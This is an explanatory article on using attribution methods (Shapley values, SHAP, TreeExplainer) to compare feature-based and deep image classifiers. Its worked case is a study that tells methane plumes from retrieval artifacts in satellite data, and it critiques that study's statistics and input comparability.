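# Comparing what feature-based and deep image classifiers learn, using explanation methods on the same task

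## Two kinds of image classifier and what an explanation measures

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to an image: tumour or healthy tissue, shirt or coat, a plume of gas or a flaw in the measurement. A learning algorithm fits the rule for assigning labels to a training set, a collection of images that people have already labelled. There are two main approaches. Experts can first turn each image into a table of measurements for the algorithm to learn from, or a deep neural network can take in the pixels directly.

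Researchers who train both kinds of model on the same task can compare their test scores, but the scores do not show which information in the image each model depends on. To find that out, they use explanation methods, which assign each input a share of the model's output. *Explainable Comparison of Feature-Based and Deep Learning Models* (Kurchaba and Schuit, 2026) uses these methods to compare the two kinds of model on methane plumes in satellite images.

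### From image to table to label

*Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) describes the older pipeline, in which people transform the raw data into features and the algorithm learns only how to map those features to an output. An engineered feature is a number computed from the image by a rule that people designed. Cancer researchers call the use of such features radiomics. According to the review *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology*, they mostly use three families of features: brightness statistics, descriptions of texture, and measurements of a lesion's shape.

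In *Feature Engineering is Not Dead*, Sen, Maiti and colleagues (2025) use rules to turn grey pictures of clothing, each 28 pixels by 28 (784 in total), into 780 features. Of these, 441 record the directions of edges in small cells of the picture, 18 record how pixels compare with their neighbours, and 321 measure how irregular the rows, columns, diagonals and small patches are, or how closely adjacent lines resemble each other. There are almost as many features as pixels, but each feature has a known meaning. A classifier using these features reached 91.23% accuracy, against 89.7% for the best earlier classifier of the same type on raw pixels.

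That classifier was a support vector machine, which separates classes with a straight or curved boundary that leaves the widest possible margin on either side. The main alternatives build on decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a sequence of threshold tests on single features. A random forest grows many such trees, each on a random subset of the samples and features, and combines their answers. *Classification of Single and Mixed Partial Discharges under Switching Voltage* (2026) applies a random forest to measurements of shape and colour from images of electrical discharges. Boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier trees. XGBoost is a widely used implementation of boosted trees.

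*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) reports that tree models consistently outperform standard deep networks on tabular data where each column is meaningful by itself and there is no strong spatial or temporal structure. It recommends deep learning for image recognition.

### From pixels to label

A convolutional network starts from the pixels and applies filters, which are small grids of weights, often three by three. The network lays a filter over one spot in the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight above it, adds up the products, and repeats this at every position to produce a new map. For instance, if the weights are −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right, the map has large positive or negative values wherever brightness changes sharply from left to right. If the image has several measured quantities for each pixel, called channels,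 the filter has weights for each channel. Training, rather than an expert, sets the weights. Later layers apply filters to the maps from earlier layers. Du and colleagues recount that in networks trained on photographs, the early filters respond to corners and textures, and later ones respond to parts of objects and then to whole objects.

Stacking more layers does not always help. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain network of 34 layers made more errors than one of 18, even on its own training images. This is odd, because the deeper network could in principle copy the shallower one and let the extra layers pass their input through unchanged. Their remedy was the skip connection. A block of layers with input $x$ produces

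$$y = F(x) + x,$$

where $F(x)$ is what the layers compute and the added $x$ is the input carried around them. If a block has nothing useful to add, training only has to push $F$ towards zero. With skip connections the error of the 34-layer network on a standard photograph benchmark fell from 28.54% to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network barely changed. This design is the residual network, or ResNet.

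The benefit of skip connections is better established than the reason for it. Kurchaba and Schuit give the common explanation that skip connections counter vanishing gradients, where the training signal fades as it passes back through many layers. Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to have caused the training problems in their own networks without skip connections, because they had checked the gradients and found them healthy.

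### What each route keeps and loses

Randomly shuffling an image's pixels doesn't change the mean, the standard deviation or any other statistic that ignores position. If every channel is shuffled the same way, the correlation between any two channels over the whole image doesn't change either. A connected plume and a scatter of isolated bright pixels can therefore have identical values for all of these features. Kurchaba and Schuit criticize the feature-based approach to their task for this reason, writing that it "breaks the spatial relationship between pixels".

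The complaint applies to averages, but not to every engineered feature. Edge directions, texture descriptions and plume elongation all depend on where the pixels lie, although they preserve only the aspects of arrangement they were designed to measure. A residual network also averages each of its final feature maps just before the classification step, but by then its filters have responded to local patterns.

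The accuracy gap between engineered features and deep networks depends on the images. On the clothing pictures, Sen and colleagues report 93–94% for deep networks, two or three points above their features. On small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, a support vector machine using their features reached 64.81%, while a network reached 92.43%. That gap overstates the value of working from pixels, because the network had already been trained on a much larger collection of photographs and the support vector machine had not. They also trained a new classifier on the features combined with the network's internal representation, which reached 93.10%. The engineered features may therefore contain a little information that the network had not extracted, though the change of classifier could account for some of the gain.

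A deep network needs more training data because it has to learn from the images what an expert would otherwise have supplied. *Multi-branch classification of diffuse cluster radio emission* (Bredberg and Tolley, 2026) compares a network that learns its filters with one whose filters are fixed in advance by a mathematical design. The task was to recognise faint, spread-out emission in radio images of galaxy clusters, and only 207 images were available. Of the four models tested, the one with only fixed filters was the best on the smallest training sets and the worst on the largest.

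Smoothing the images beforehand, which brings out faint extended emission, also helped. The average accuracy of their strongest model, a combination of fixed and learned filters, rose from 0.76 to 0.86. A network could in principle learn to smooth, but Bredberg and Tolley think it unlikely to do so reliably from so few examples while it is also learning to classify. (They add that their images, once shrunk for the network, lacked the resolution for it. And the smoothed set leaves out 26 clusters, none of which has diffuse emission, so the two accuracies come from different test images.)

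There is no fixed number of images at which a network becomes the better choice. *Deep learning from the crowd Fundamentals of morphological galaxy classification* (2026) reports very good results from retraining a whole network on more than 5,000 galaxy images, with performance declining as the set shrinks towards 1,000. Below about 250 images, training only the last layer worked better. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends engineered features when the dataset is too small for end-to-end training. Rundo and Militello (2024), in *Image biomarkers and explainable AI*, warn that even a large dataset can lead to overfitting if it has little variety, because the model can fit peculiarities of its training images that do not recur elsewhere.

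Comparisons of this kind often report two scores, ROC-AUC and average precision. ROC-AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall (the share of positive images the model flags) against the share of negative images it flags, as the decision threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of flagged images that are positive) against recall. Random guessing gets a ROC-AUC of 0.5 on any test set, but its average precision is about equal to the share of positives, so average precisions from test sets with different shares of positives are not directly comparable.

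The two kinds of classifier are often about equally accurate. *Diagnostic accuracy of radiomics and artificial intelligence models*, a meta-analysis of studies on whether head and neck cancer has spread to the lymph nodes, found a pooled area under the curve of 92% for deep learning and 91% for hand-crafted features, with no significant difference. These figures come from internal validation only. Even if they held up in other hospitals, they would not show whether the two kinds of model depend on the same signs of disease.

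### Attributions and the Shapley value

An attribution is a number that represents one input's share of one prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution from interpretability and explanation, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can predict or audit a model's behaviour from its structure. Explanation is a broader category that includes attribution and other methods, such as showing a similar case from the training data. The attributions discussed here are post-hoc, meaning an analyst computes them from a finished model without changing it.

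Dividing credit among inputs is harder when the amount each one adds depends on which others are present. Suppose a classifier's output is 0.2 with no information about the image, 0.6 with feature A alone, 0.3 with feature B alone, and 0.9 with both. Together the two features raise the output by 0.7. If A comes first, it adds 0.4 and B then adds 0.3. If B comes first, it adds 0.1 and A then adds 0.6. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced into game theory in 1953, averages over both. A receives (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5 and B receives (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2, which sum to 0.7.

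For a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, write $v(S)$ for the output when only the inputs in the subset $S$ are present. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds when it joins the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orderings in which exactly those inputs come before $i$. With two inputs, it is always one half, as in the example.

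Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP family of methods on this formula. Their main argument for it is that, among methods that express a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions. First, the contributions and the starting value (0.2 above) must add up to the model's output. Second, a missing input must get no credit. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that input's credit must not fall.

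The formula takes a lot of computation. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, and a single-channel 32-by-32-pixel image has 1,024 inputs. In practice, analysts use methods tailored to the model, such as TreeExplainer, which uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values, and expected gradients, which approximates them for neural networks.

The definition also leaves the meaning of $v(S)$ open, because most models cannot run with an input missing. One option fills in the absent inputs with values from a background set of reference cases, regardless of the present inputs. Another averages the output over cases that share the present inputs' values. Sarpong and Commey point out that these agree only when the features are independent, and engineered features rarely are. If a model uses A and ignores B, in data where B is always an exact copy of A, the background-set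 option gives A all the credit. Averaging over matching cases gives A and B half each, because B predicts the output as well as A does. Only the background-set option describes what this model uses. The uniqueness result does not settle the choice, since it applies only once $v$ is fixed. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

### Three meanings of "what a model learned"

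Kurchaba and Schuit say they use explanations to understand differences in the "learning processes" of their models. "What a model learned" can mean which inputs the finished model relies on, what it computes from them, or how it came to do so during training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make much the same distinction between why a model gave a particular output, what computations it performs, and why those computations developed. Each question calls for different tools. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that give credit to input features, internal components of the model, and individual training examples.

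Shapley values of features are direct evidence of what a classifier relies on, subject to the choice of $v$. They are much weaker evidence of how it computes its output, because classifiers that compute different things can have identical attributions. In the earlier classifier, A and B reinforce each other, adding 0.4 and 0.1 separately but 0.7 together. A second classifier might output 0.2 with no information, 0.7 with A alone, 0.4 with B alone and 0.9 with both. Each feature then adds a fixed amount regardless of the other, but the attributions are again 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B.

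People write the rules that compute engineered features, so part of a feature-based classifier's computation is documented. For a deep network, the explanation attributes the output to pixels. High attribution along the edge of a plume shows that those pixels mattered, but not whether the network used the plume's outline, its brightness, or its contrast with the ground behind it.

Attributions to a finished model's inputs provide almost no information about its training. Two models may rely on different inputs because their architectures differ, because they had different training images or a different random start, or because one of them never received the input in question. Distinguishing these causes requires retraining the models under changed conditions or examining them at intermediate stages of training. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) takes the second approach. It measures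 each feature's role at regular intervals throughout training, because a snapshot at the end does not show how that role arose. Most interpretability research still treats a trained model as static, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

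## A worked case: methane plumes and false detections in satellite images

Human activity releases methane from coal mines, oil and gas sites, landfills and farms, and a small number of very large sources account for a substantial part of it. The satellite instrument TROPOMI has mapped methane across the globe daily since late 2017, in pixels as small as 7 by 5.5 kilometres. It measures sunlight reflected from the ground, and software uses the missing wavelengths to estimate how much methane the light passed through. This calculation, called the retrieval, can go wrong in haze or over coastlines, water, steep terrain, or ground that changes abruptly in brightness. Some of the errors look like plumes, and Kurchaba and Schuit trained their models to tell these retrieval artifacts apart from real emissions.

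Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2025) report in *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* that current retrieval methods for three instruments sharper than TROPOMI also produce many false detections, which people have to check by hand.

### The existing pipeline

Schuit, Maasakkers and colleagues (2023), in *Automated detection and monitoring of methane super-emitters using satellite data*, describe a two-step detection system. They cut each orbit into overlapping patches of 32 by 32 pixels, each covering at least about 176 by 232 kilometres. A small convolutional network, trained on 828 patches with plumes and 2,242 without, gives each patch a plume score between 0 and 1. Its only input is the methane map, rescaled against the local background. Patches that score above 0.5 go on to the second step.

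An artifact can have the same methane pattern as a plume, so the second step also uses other measurements. It turns each flagged patch into 41 engineered features, and a support vector machine (called SVC in both papers) uses them to classify the patch. Many of the features describe the pixels inside a plume outline, which also comes from the first network. Schuit and colleagues use Grad-CAM, a technique that marks the regions of an image that contributed most to a network's output, and multiply this map by the methane enhancement. Starting from the pixel where this product is highest, they extend the outline through neighbouring pixels where methane is more than 1.8 standard deviations above the patch's mean. A looser threshold of 0.8 gives a second, low-confidence outline.

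The features represent the checks a human expert would make. If the methane pattern matches that of ground brightness (albedo) or airborne particles (aerosol), the enhancement is probably an error, so several features are correlations between methane and those quantities. A real plume should stretch in the direction of the wind, so another feature is the angle between the plume and the wind. Schuit and colleagues left out latitude, longitude and distance to known gas infrastructure so that the classifier would not be biased towards places with a history of leaks.

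In 2021 the first network flagged 26,444 of 794,395 patches. The SVC classified 10,430 of these as plumes, and 4,869 remained after duplicates were removed. People then confirmed 2,974 as plumes, labelled another 745 as possible plumes, and judged the rest, nearly a quarter, to be false detections.

The same pipeline now supplies the Methane Hotspot Explorer, a public map of large plumes. The European weather centre, ECMWF, announced its launch in *New CAMS application published* (2025). Two experts independently check each detection before it appears on the map. A better second step would save them time and let more real plumes through.

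### Five models, two sets of inputs

Kurchaba and Schuit kept the first step and compared five candidates for the second. Three are feature-based: an SVC like the existing one, a random forest, and XGBoost. The other two are residual networks with 18 and 34 layers (ResNet-18 and ResNet-34), which take 15 channels for each patch. The table groups all the inputs by the kind of information they carry.

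| Information | Engineered features (41) | Image channels (15) |
|---|---|---|
| First network's output | Plume score (1) | Plume mask: the outline multiplied by the score (1) |
| Methane | Spread and shape of the distribution of values; background variation; size, strength and estimated mass of the plume (11) | Concentration; enhancement above background; precision of the measurement (3) |
| Plume geometry and wind | Length; elongation; wind speed; angle between plume and wind (4) | Eastward wind; northward wind (2) |
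| Ground | Mean albedo; correlations of methane with albedo and surface pressure; land and coast fractions; angle to the coast (10) | Albedo; altitude; surface pressure; surface type; snow indicator (5) |
| Aerosol and cloud | Mean aerosol; correlation of methane with aerosol; closeness and angle to clouds (8) | Aerosol; cloud fraction (2) |
| Measurement quality | Share of valid pixels; mean quality value; mean misfit; correlation of methane with misfit (7) | Quality value; misfit (2) |

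"Misfit" here is the quantity both papers call χ². It measures how poorly the retrieval's model of the light matches the light the satellite recorded. Many features come in pairs, either one for each outline, or one for the plume's surroundings and one for the whole patch.

The 2023 SVC was trained on 843 patches. Because deep networks need more data, Kurchaba and Schuit assembled 8,883 training patches (6,085 plumes and 2,798 artifacts) from observations between April 2019 and August 2024. They added real detections rather than rotated or mirrored copies. A separate test set has 276 plumes and 286 artifacts. All five models used the same patches.

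They tuned each model by random search, which tries random combinations of settings and keeps the best. They ranked the combinations by average precision under five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training set into five parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other four. The search covered nine settings for XGBoost but only four for the residual networks (input scaling, activation function, learning rate and batch size). It left out weight penalties, which can matter when a large network learns from a few thousand images. Schuit and colleagues had also enlarged the first network's training data eightfold by rotating and flipping patches. The residual networks may therefore have had more room for improvement than the tree models.

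### Accuracy

The cross-validation figures below are means and standard deviations over the five folds. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of plumes a model accepts and the share of artifacts it rejects.

| Model | Average precision, folds | Average precision, test | ROC-AUC, folds | ROC-AUC, test | Balanced accuracy, folds | Balanced accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVC | 0.918 ± 0.012 | 0.919 | 0.869 ± 0.017 | 0.928 | 0.768 ± 0.024 | 0.843 |
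| Random forest | 0.948 ± 0.008 | 0.917 | 0.908 ± 0.014 | 0.927 | 0.809 ± 0.015 | 0.852 |
| XGBoost | 0.944 ± 0.013 | 0.922 | 0.905 ± 0.018 | 0.929 | 0.801 ± 0.022 | 0.859 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.905 ± 0.047 | 0.937 | 0.869 ± 0.044 | 0.939 | 0.771 ± 0.066 | 0.847 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.918 ± 0.034 | 0.929 | 0.888 ± 0.043 | 0.934 | 0.829 ± 0.055 | 0.836 |

In cross-validation, the tree models have the best average precision and ROC-AUC, and the random forest varies least between folds. On the test set, ResNet-18 is best on both metrics. Kurchaba and Schuit attribute the change in ranking to class balance. The folds keep the training set's ratio of two plumes to every artifact, while the test set has almost equal numbers of each. The researchers conclude that the tree models are preferable when robustness to imbalance matters most, and ResNet-18 when the priority is separating plumes from artifacts.

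### Does class balance explain the new ranking?

All the models were trained on the same two-to-one mixture, and only the test set was balanced. The paper credits ResNet-18's result to spatial learning from "sufficient and well-balanced training data", but it has no experiment with balanced training data to support that.

Class balance affects average precision. Suppose a classifier accepts 90% of plumes and wrongly accepts 20% of artifacts. If plumes make up 68.5% of the patches, as in cross-validation, 91% of the patches it accepts are plumes. If they make up 49.1%, as in the test set, only 81% of the patches the same classifier accepts are plumes. The effect can be far larger when the positive class is rare. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing scores for image analysis, includes a simulation of such a case in which ROC-AUC is 0.95 but average precision is only 0.32. The random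 forest's drop in average precision from 0.948 to 0.917 therefore doesn't show that it did worse on the test set.

ROC-AUC does not depend on class shares, as *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) stresses. If the test set had differed from the folds only in its share of plumes, each model's ROC-AUC should have stayed about the same. Instead, all five rose, by between 0.019 (random forest) and 0.070 (ResNet-18), and the models' order changed, so something other than the class shares must have raised them.

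Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the class shares either, as long as the decision threshold stays fixed. On this metric, the order changed in the opposite direction. ResNet-34 led in cross-validation, the setting that supposedly favours trees, and XGBoost led on the test set.

Several other causes are possible. The test patches may be easier, and Kurchaba and Schuit do not state how they chose them. If they refitted the final models on the whole training set, as is usual, those models had a quarter more data than the models in each fold, which could help deep networks most. Chance may also have contributed. To isolate the effect of balance, one could randomly discard plumes from each validation fold until the classes are equal, then score the existing models again. If balance is the cause, ResNet-18 should overtake the trees there too.

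The two-to-one mixture also probably differs from the pipeline's real workload, which likely contains more false detections than plumes. In 2021 the SVC classified only 39% of the flagged patches as plumes, and people rejected some of those. It is unlikely to have missed enough plumes to make them the majority, since it caught 93% of the plumes in its own test. If plumes were 30% of flagged patches, the classifier in the example above would have a precision of only 66%.

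### How large a gap could chance produce?

On the test set ResNet-18 leads XGBoost by 0.010 in ROC-AUC. A different sample of 562 patches would have given somewhat different areas, and a formula by Hanley and McNeil estimates how much they would vary. *A comparison of per sample global scaling and per gene normalization methods*, a study of gene activity data, writes it out in full. For an area $A$, $n_p$ plumes and $n_a$ artifacts, the standard error is

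$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_p-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_a-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_p\,n_a}},$$

with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. $Q_1$ approximates the chance that two random plumes both score higher than a random artifact, and $Q_2$ the chance that one random plume scores higher than two random artifacts. For $A = 0.93$ with 276 plumes and 286 artifacts, the numerator is 10.18 and the denominator 78,936, so the standard error is about 0.011. A 95% interval around 0.93 runs from 0.908 to 0.952 and contains the test scores of all five models.

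The formula uses only the area and the class sizes, but it seems to be a good enough approximation. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it with a method that uses the full set of scores and found close agreement on 40 datasets.

An interval around one model's score is still not a test of the difference between two. Both models scored the same patches, so an unusually hard sample would lower both areas, and part of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If $r$ is the correlation between the two estimated areas, the standard error of their difference is

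$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2r\,SE_1 SE_2}.$$

With both standard errors at 0.011, the standard error of the difference is 0.016 for $r = 0$, 0.011 for $r = 0.5$ and 0.007 for $r = 0.8$. The gap of 0.010 would reach the usual 5% significance level only if $r$ were about 0.9 or higher. Such a high correlation is possible, since both models receive the first network's score, but calculating $r$ requires both models' predictions for every patch, and summary scores are not enough.

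DeLong's test is a paired test that estimates the variances and the covariance directly from those predictions. Another paired test, available in the software package *pROC*, resamples the test cases with replacement, 2,000 times by default, and recomputes both areas and their difference each time.

The test set is also small for a gap of this size. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated that detecting an improvement in AUC from 0.80 to 0.82 with 80% probability takes between 909 and 3,709 cases per class, depending on the type of data and the correlation between the tests. AUC estimates vary less near 0.93 than near 0.80, but the gap here is half as wide. By the formulas above, with $r = 0.8$, detecting it would take about 1,100 patches of each class, four times as many as the test set has.

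Even a significant paired result would apply only to these two trained models. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains that DeLong's test treats the models as fixed and accounts only for the choice of test cases. Retraining ResNet-18 might well shift its score by more than 0.010. Its ROC-AUC had a standard deviation of 0.044 between folds, about five times what the Hanley–McNeil formula predicts for folds of that size. Differences between the folds may explain part of this, but the random forest's standard deviation on the same task was only 0.014.

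The standard deviations between folds can't replace a statistical test, because the folds share most of their training data. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, found that common tests which ignore this overlap produce a false positive about 19% of the time when comparing equally good models, instead of the intended 5%. Kurchaba and Schuit report no test or interval for the differences between their models, which is common. Of the 1,875 model comparisons that Zeng and colleagues screened, 54% did not clearly report either.

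The five models perform about equally well on the test set, according to the published results. This makes their explanations easier to compare, because a difference in what two models rely on is harder to interpret when one model performs worse.

### What the attributions showed

Kurchaba and Schuit explained three of the five models. They used TreeExplainer for the random forest and XGBoost. For ResNet-18, they used a gradient-based approximation with a background set of 50 random images. They ranked the inputs to each model by mean absolute attribution.

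The next table lists the ten highest-ranked features for each tree model. The last column gives the ranking that Schuit and colleagues published for their 2023 SVC. They used a different method, scrambling one feature at a time and measuring the effect. A dash means the feature is outside the top ten.

| Feature | Random forest | XGBoost | SVC of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network's plume score | 1 | 1 | 2 |
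| Mean quality value, high-confidence outline | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Methane–aerosol correlation near the plume | 3 | 2 | – |
| Plume elongation | 4 | 4 | – |
| Mean quality value, low-confidence outline | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Methane–misfit correlation near the plume | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Land fraction | 7 | 7 | – |
| Methane–albedo correlation near the plume | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Maximum enhancement | 9 | – | 7 |
| Kurtosis of methane values | 10 | – | – |
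| Wind speed | – | 9 | – |
| Angle between plume and wind | – | 10 | 9 |

The two tree models share eight of their top ten features. The other two describe wind in XGBoost, and the strength and distribution of the methane signal in the random forest. Kurchaba and Schuit suggest that boosting makes better use of features that help only in combination, such as wind and plume shape, but they say this needs further analysis.

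In the random forest, a high plume score pushes the prediction towards "plume", as expected. The paper reports that low values of the methane–aerosol correlation push the prediction towards "artifact", but it also states that a high value typically indicates an artifact, and it does not explain the discrepancy. "Low" may mean strongly negative here, since a close inverse match between methane and aerosol might also be a sign of retrieval error.

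The most important channel for ResNet-18 is the plume mask, which contains the first network's score, and albedo is also among the most important. The quality value and aerosol rank in the middle or near the bottom, although features derived from them rank near the top for the trees. Single channels also tend to push ResNet-18's predictions in both directions, while most features push the trees' predictions in only one direction.

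The paper also maps pixel attributions for two patches. In the patch that ResNet-18 classified as a plume, the methane and mask channels have strong positive attributions along the plume. In the patch that it classified as an artifact, the attributions are much weaker overall, and the misfit channel counts against a plume where the mask marks one.

Kurchaba and Schuit write that the network "may have learned" to compare the albedo pattern with the methane pattern, and that the lower rank of albedo in the tree models "may suggest" that those models don't fully use it. They are more confident that both kinds of model depend mainly on information about the plume, that the network uses the plume's spatial structure, and that the tree models make up for missing spatial information by relying on more of the other features.

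The ranking from 2023 complicates the albedo result. There the methane–albedo correlation came fourth out of 41, ahead of every aerosol feature. The SVC had far fewer training patches and the ranking method was different, so the positions are not strictly comparable. Still, an engineered albedo feature can evidently matter a great deal to a feature-based model. Its lower position in the trees may have more to do with the learning algorithm or the training data than with a loss of information when pixels become features. (Nor is a feature's rank among 41 on the same footing as a channel's rank among 15.)

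Attributions for the two remaining models, the SVC and ResNet-34, would have helped. The SVC is the type of model already in use, and explaining the retrained version would show whether albedo still ranks high after training on 8,883 patches. Explaining ResNet-34 would show whether albedo also ranks high in a second network or only in one training run.

### Did both kinds of model have the same information?

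The most striking agreement between the trees and ResNet-18 is that both depend heavily on the first network's score, which both received as an input. Kurchaba and Schuit say that ResNet-18's attributions confirm the finding from the trees. The agreement shows that the score is useful for this task, but not that a network working from raw measurements would rely on the same evidence as a model working from expert features.

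The score also blurs the distinction between the two families, because this leading "engineered" feature is the output of a convolutional network. By the definitions in the appendix, 31 of the other 40 features depend on a plume outline, which comes from the first network's Grad-CAM map. The tree models therefore receive some spatial information that a deep network has already extracted. A proper comparison would require retraining all the models without the score and with outlines drawn by a fixed rule.

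The plume mask is also hard to interpret because it combines the score with the position and shape of the outline, and a high attribution could come from any of these. Giving ResNet-18 a plain outline and the score as separate inputs would help to tell them apart.

The network receives the value of every channel at every pixel, including altitude, the snow indicator and the precision of each methane measurement, which have no direct counterpart among the features. It also receives the methane concentration itself, whereas the features describe only how methane varies within the patch.

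These extra channels could indirectly reveal where a patch is, because background methane varies with latitude and altitude, and a map of the terrain nearly identifies a place. About three quarters of the plumes confirmed in 2021 came from clusters of repeated detections, according to Schuit and colleagues, so a model that recognised locations could do well without learning much about plumes. They had left coordinates out of the features to prevent this. It is unknown whether ResNet-18 recognises locations, but one could find out by testing it only on places absent from its training data.

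The tree models also have advantages. TROPOMI's pixels are more than twice as large at the edge of its view as directly below the satellite, and the trees' features for plume mass, length and elongation account for this. None of the network's 15 input channels gives pixel size. The trees also receive the angle between plume and wind as a feature, while the network has to derive it from a plume image aligned with the satellite's track and a wind given in compass directions. The rotation between the two varies with latitude.

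The labels are expert judgements. Schuit and colleagues designed the features to represent what an expert looks at when deciding whether a plume is genuine. If the experts who labelled the larger dataset used the same criteria, the feature-based models received inputs that represent those criteria. A high score then partly means that a model reproduces the experts' judgements, including any mistakes.

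### Checks before explaining a pair of models

The methane study passes the most basic check, since all its models were trained on the same patches and evaluated on the same test set. But the test cases must also be new to the models. The pipeline's windows overlap by half, so one plume can appear in up to four patches. If some of these are in the training set and others in the test set, a model can score well by memorizing the plume, and a network with access to every pixel may be better at that than a forest with 41 summary numbers. All patches from one plume should therefore be on the same side of the split, but the paper does not say whether they are.

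The next check is to list each model's inputs and remove the differences where possible. For methane, that means dropping altitude, snow and absolute concentration from the network's channels, or adding summaries of them to the feature table. If albedo still ranks high in the network and low in the trees, the different inputs are less likely to be the reason.

The models should have comparable accuracy both at the threshold where people will use them and on average over all thresholds. On the test set, ResNet-18 has the higher ROC-AUC and XGBoost the higher balanced accuracy, so which model looks better depends on the score. A paired interval for each difference shows whether the difference is worth explaining. *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors* reports such intervals for a test set of only 50 patients, and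 states that this is too few to establish that one model is better.

Models with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. On the 562 test patches, ResNet-18's balanced accuracy of 0.847 corresponds to about 86 errors, and XGBoost's 0.859 to about 79. If the models share 70 of these errors, only 25 patches are classified correctly by one model and incorrectly by the other, and the different attributions may describe different ways of reaching nearly the same decisions. If they share only 20, there are 125 such patches. Kurchaba and Schuit do not report the overlap. McNemar's test, which the spinal tumour study also uses, compares the number of patches that only the first model gets right with the number that only the second gets right. These patches are the best place to compare attributions, because a difference in what the models rely on may have changed the answer.

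## Computing attributions for models on engineered features

Kurchaba and Schuit ranked the features of their two tree models with TreeExplainer, an algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues. It uses the structure of the tree to compute $v(S)$, the output when only the features in $S$ are known.

### What a tree returns when features are unknown

The calculation starts at the root. At each test, if the feature is known, the calculation follows the branch that the patch would take. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training cases that went down it.

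Suppose a tree outputs 1 (plume) if a patch has both a high plume score and a good quality value, and 0 otherwise. It tests the score first. Of 100 training patches, 40 have both properties, 10 have only the high score, 10 have only the good quality, and 40 have neither. For a patch with both properties, the tree returns the following values:

| Known features | Calculation | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
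| None | 50/100 × 40/50 | 0.4 |
| Score | 40/50 | 0.8 |
| Quality | 50/100 | 0.5 |
| Both | | 1 |

The score adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. Quality adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its value is 0.15. TreeExplainer computes these values for every tree, then averages them for a forest or adds them up for boosted trees.

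### Avoiding the list of subsets

The methane table has 41 features and therefore about 2.2 trillion subsets. But a leaf's contribution to $v(S)$ depends only on the features tested on the path to that leaf. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), a paper on faster Shapley algorithms, expresses this as a product. In simplified notation,

$$v(S) = \sum_{\ell} \nu_\ell \prod_{j \in S} o_{j\ell} \prod_{j \notin S} z_{j\ell},$$

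where $\nu_\ell$ is the value at leaf $\ell$ and the products run over the features on its path. The factor $o_{j\ell}$ is 1 if the patch passes the path's tests on feature $j$, and 0 if it fails one. The factor $z_{j\ell}$ is the fraction of training cases that stayed on the path at those tests. A path with six features has only 64 relevant subsets, however wide the table is.

TreeExplainer also avoids listing those 64 subsets. Because the Shapley weight of a subset depends only on its size, the algorithm keeps one running total for each size as it moves down the tree. Each new feature on the path updates the totals, since every earlier subset either gains that feature or stays as it is. At the leaf, the algorithm reverses the update for one feature $j$ at a time to get $w_j$, the weighted total for subsets of the other features. The leaf then adds $w_j\,(o_{j\ell} - z_{j\ell})\,\nu_\ell$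 to feature $j$'s attribution.

In the example, only one leaf has a nonzero value. For the score, $o - z$ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the total for the other feature is 0.9, the average of 1 (quality known) and 0.8 (quality unknown). The score's credit is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, as before.

For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, Tree SHAP takes on the order of $TLD^2$ steps, whereas enumerating the subsets of $M$ features takes on the order of $TLM2^M$. With 500 trees of 100 leaves and depth 10, that is about 5 million steps per patch instead of more than $10^{18}$. Lundberg and colleagues checked Tree SHAP against enumeration on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

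### From single patches to a ranking

To turn attributions for single predictions into a ranking for the whole model, analysts usually average the absolute values over $n$ patches:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \bigl|\phi_j(x_k)\bigr|.$$

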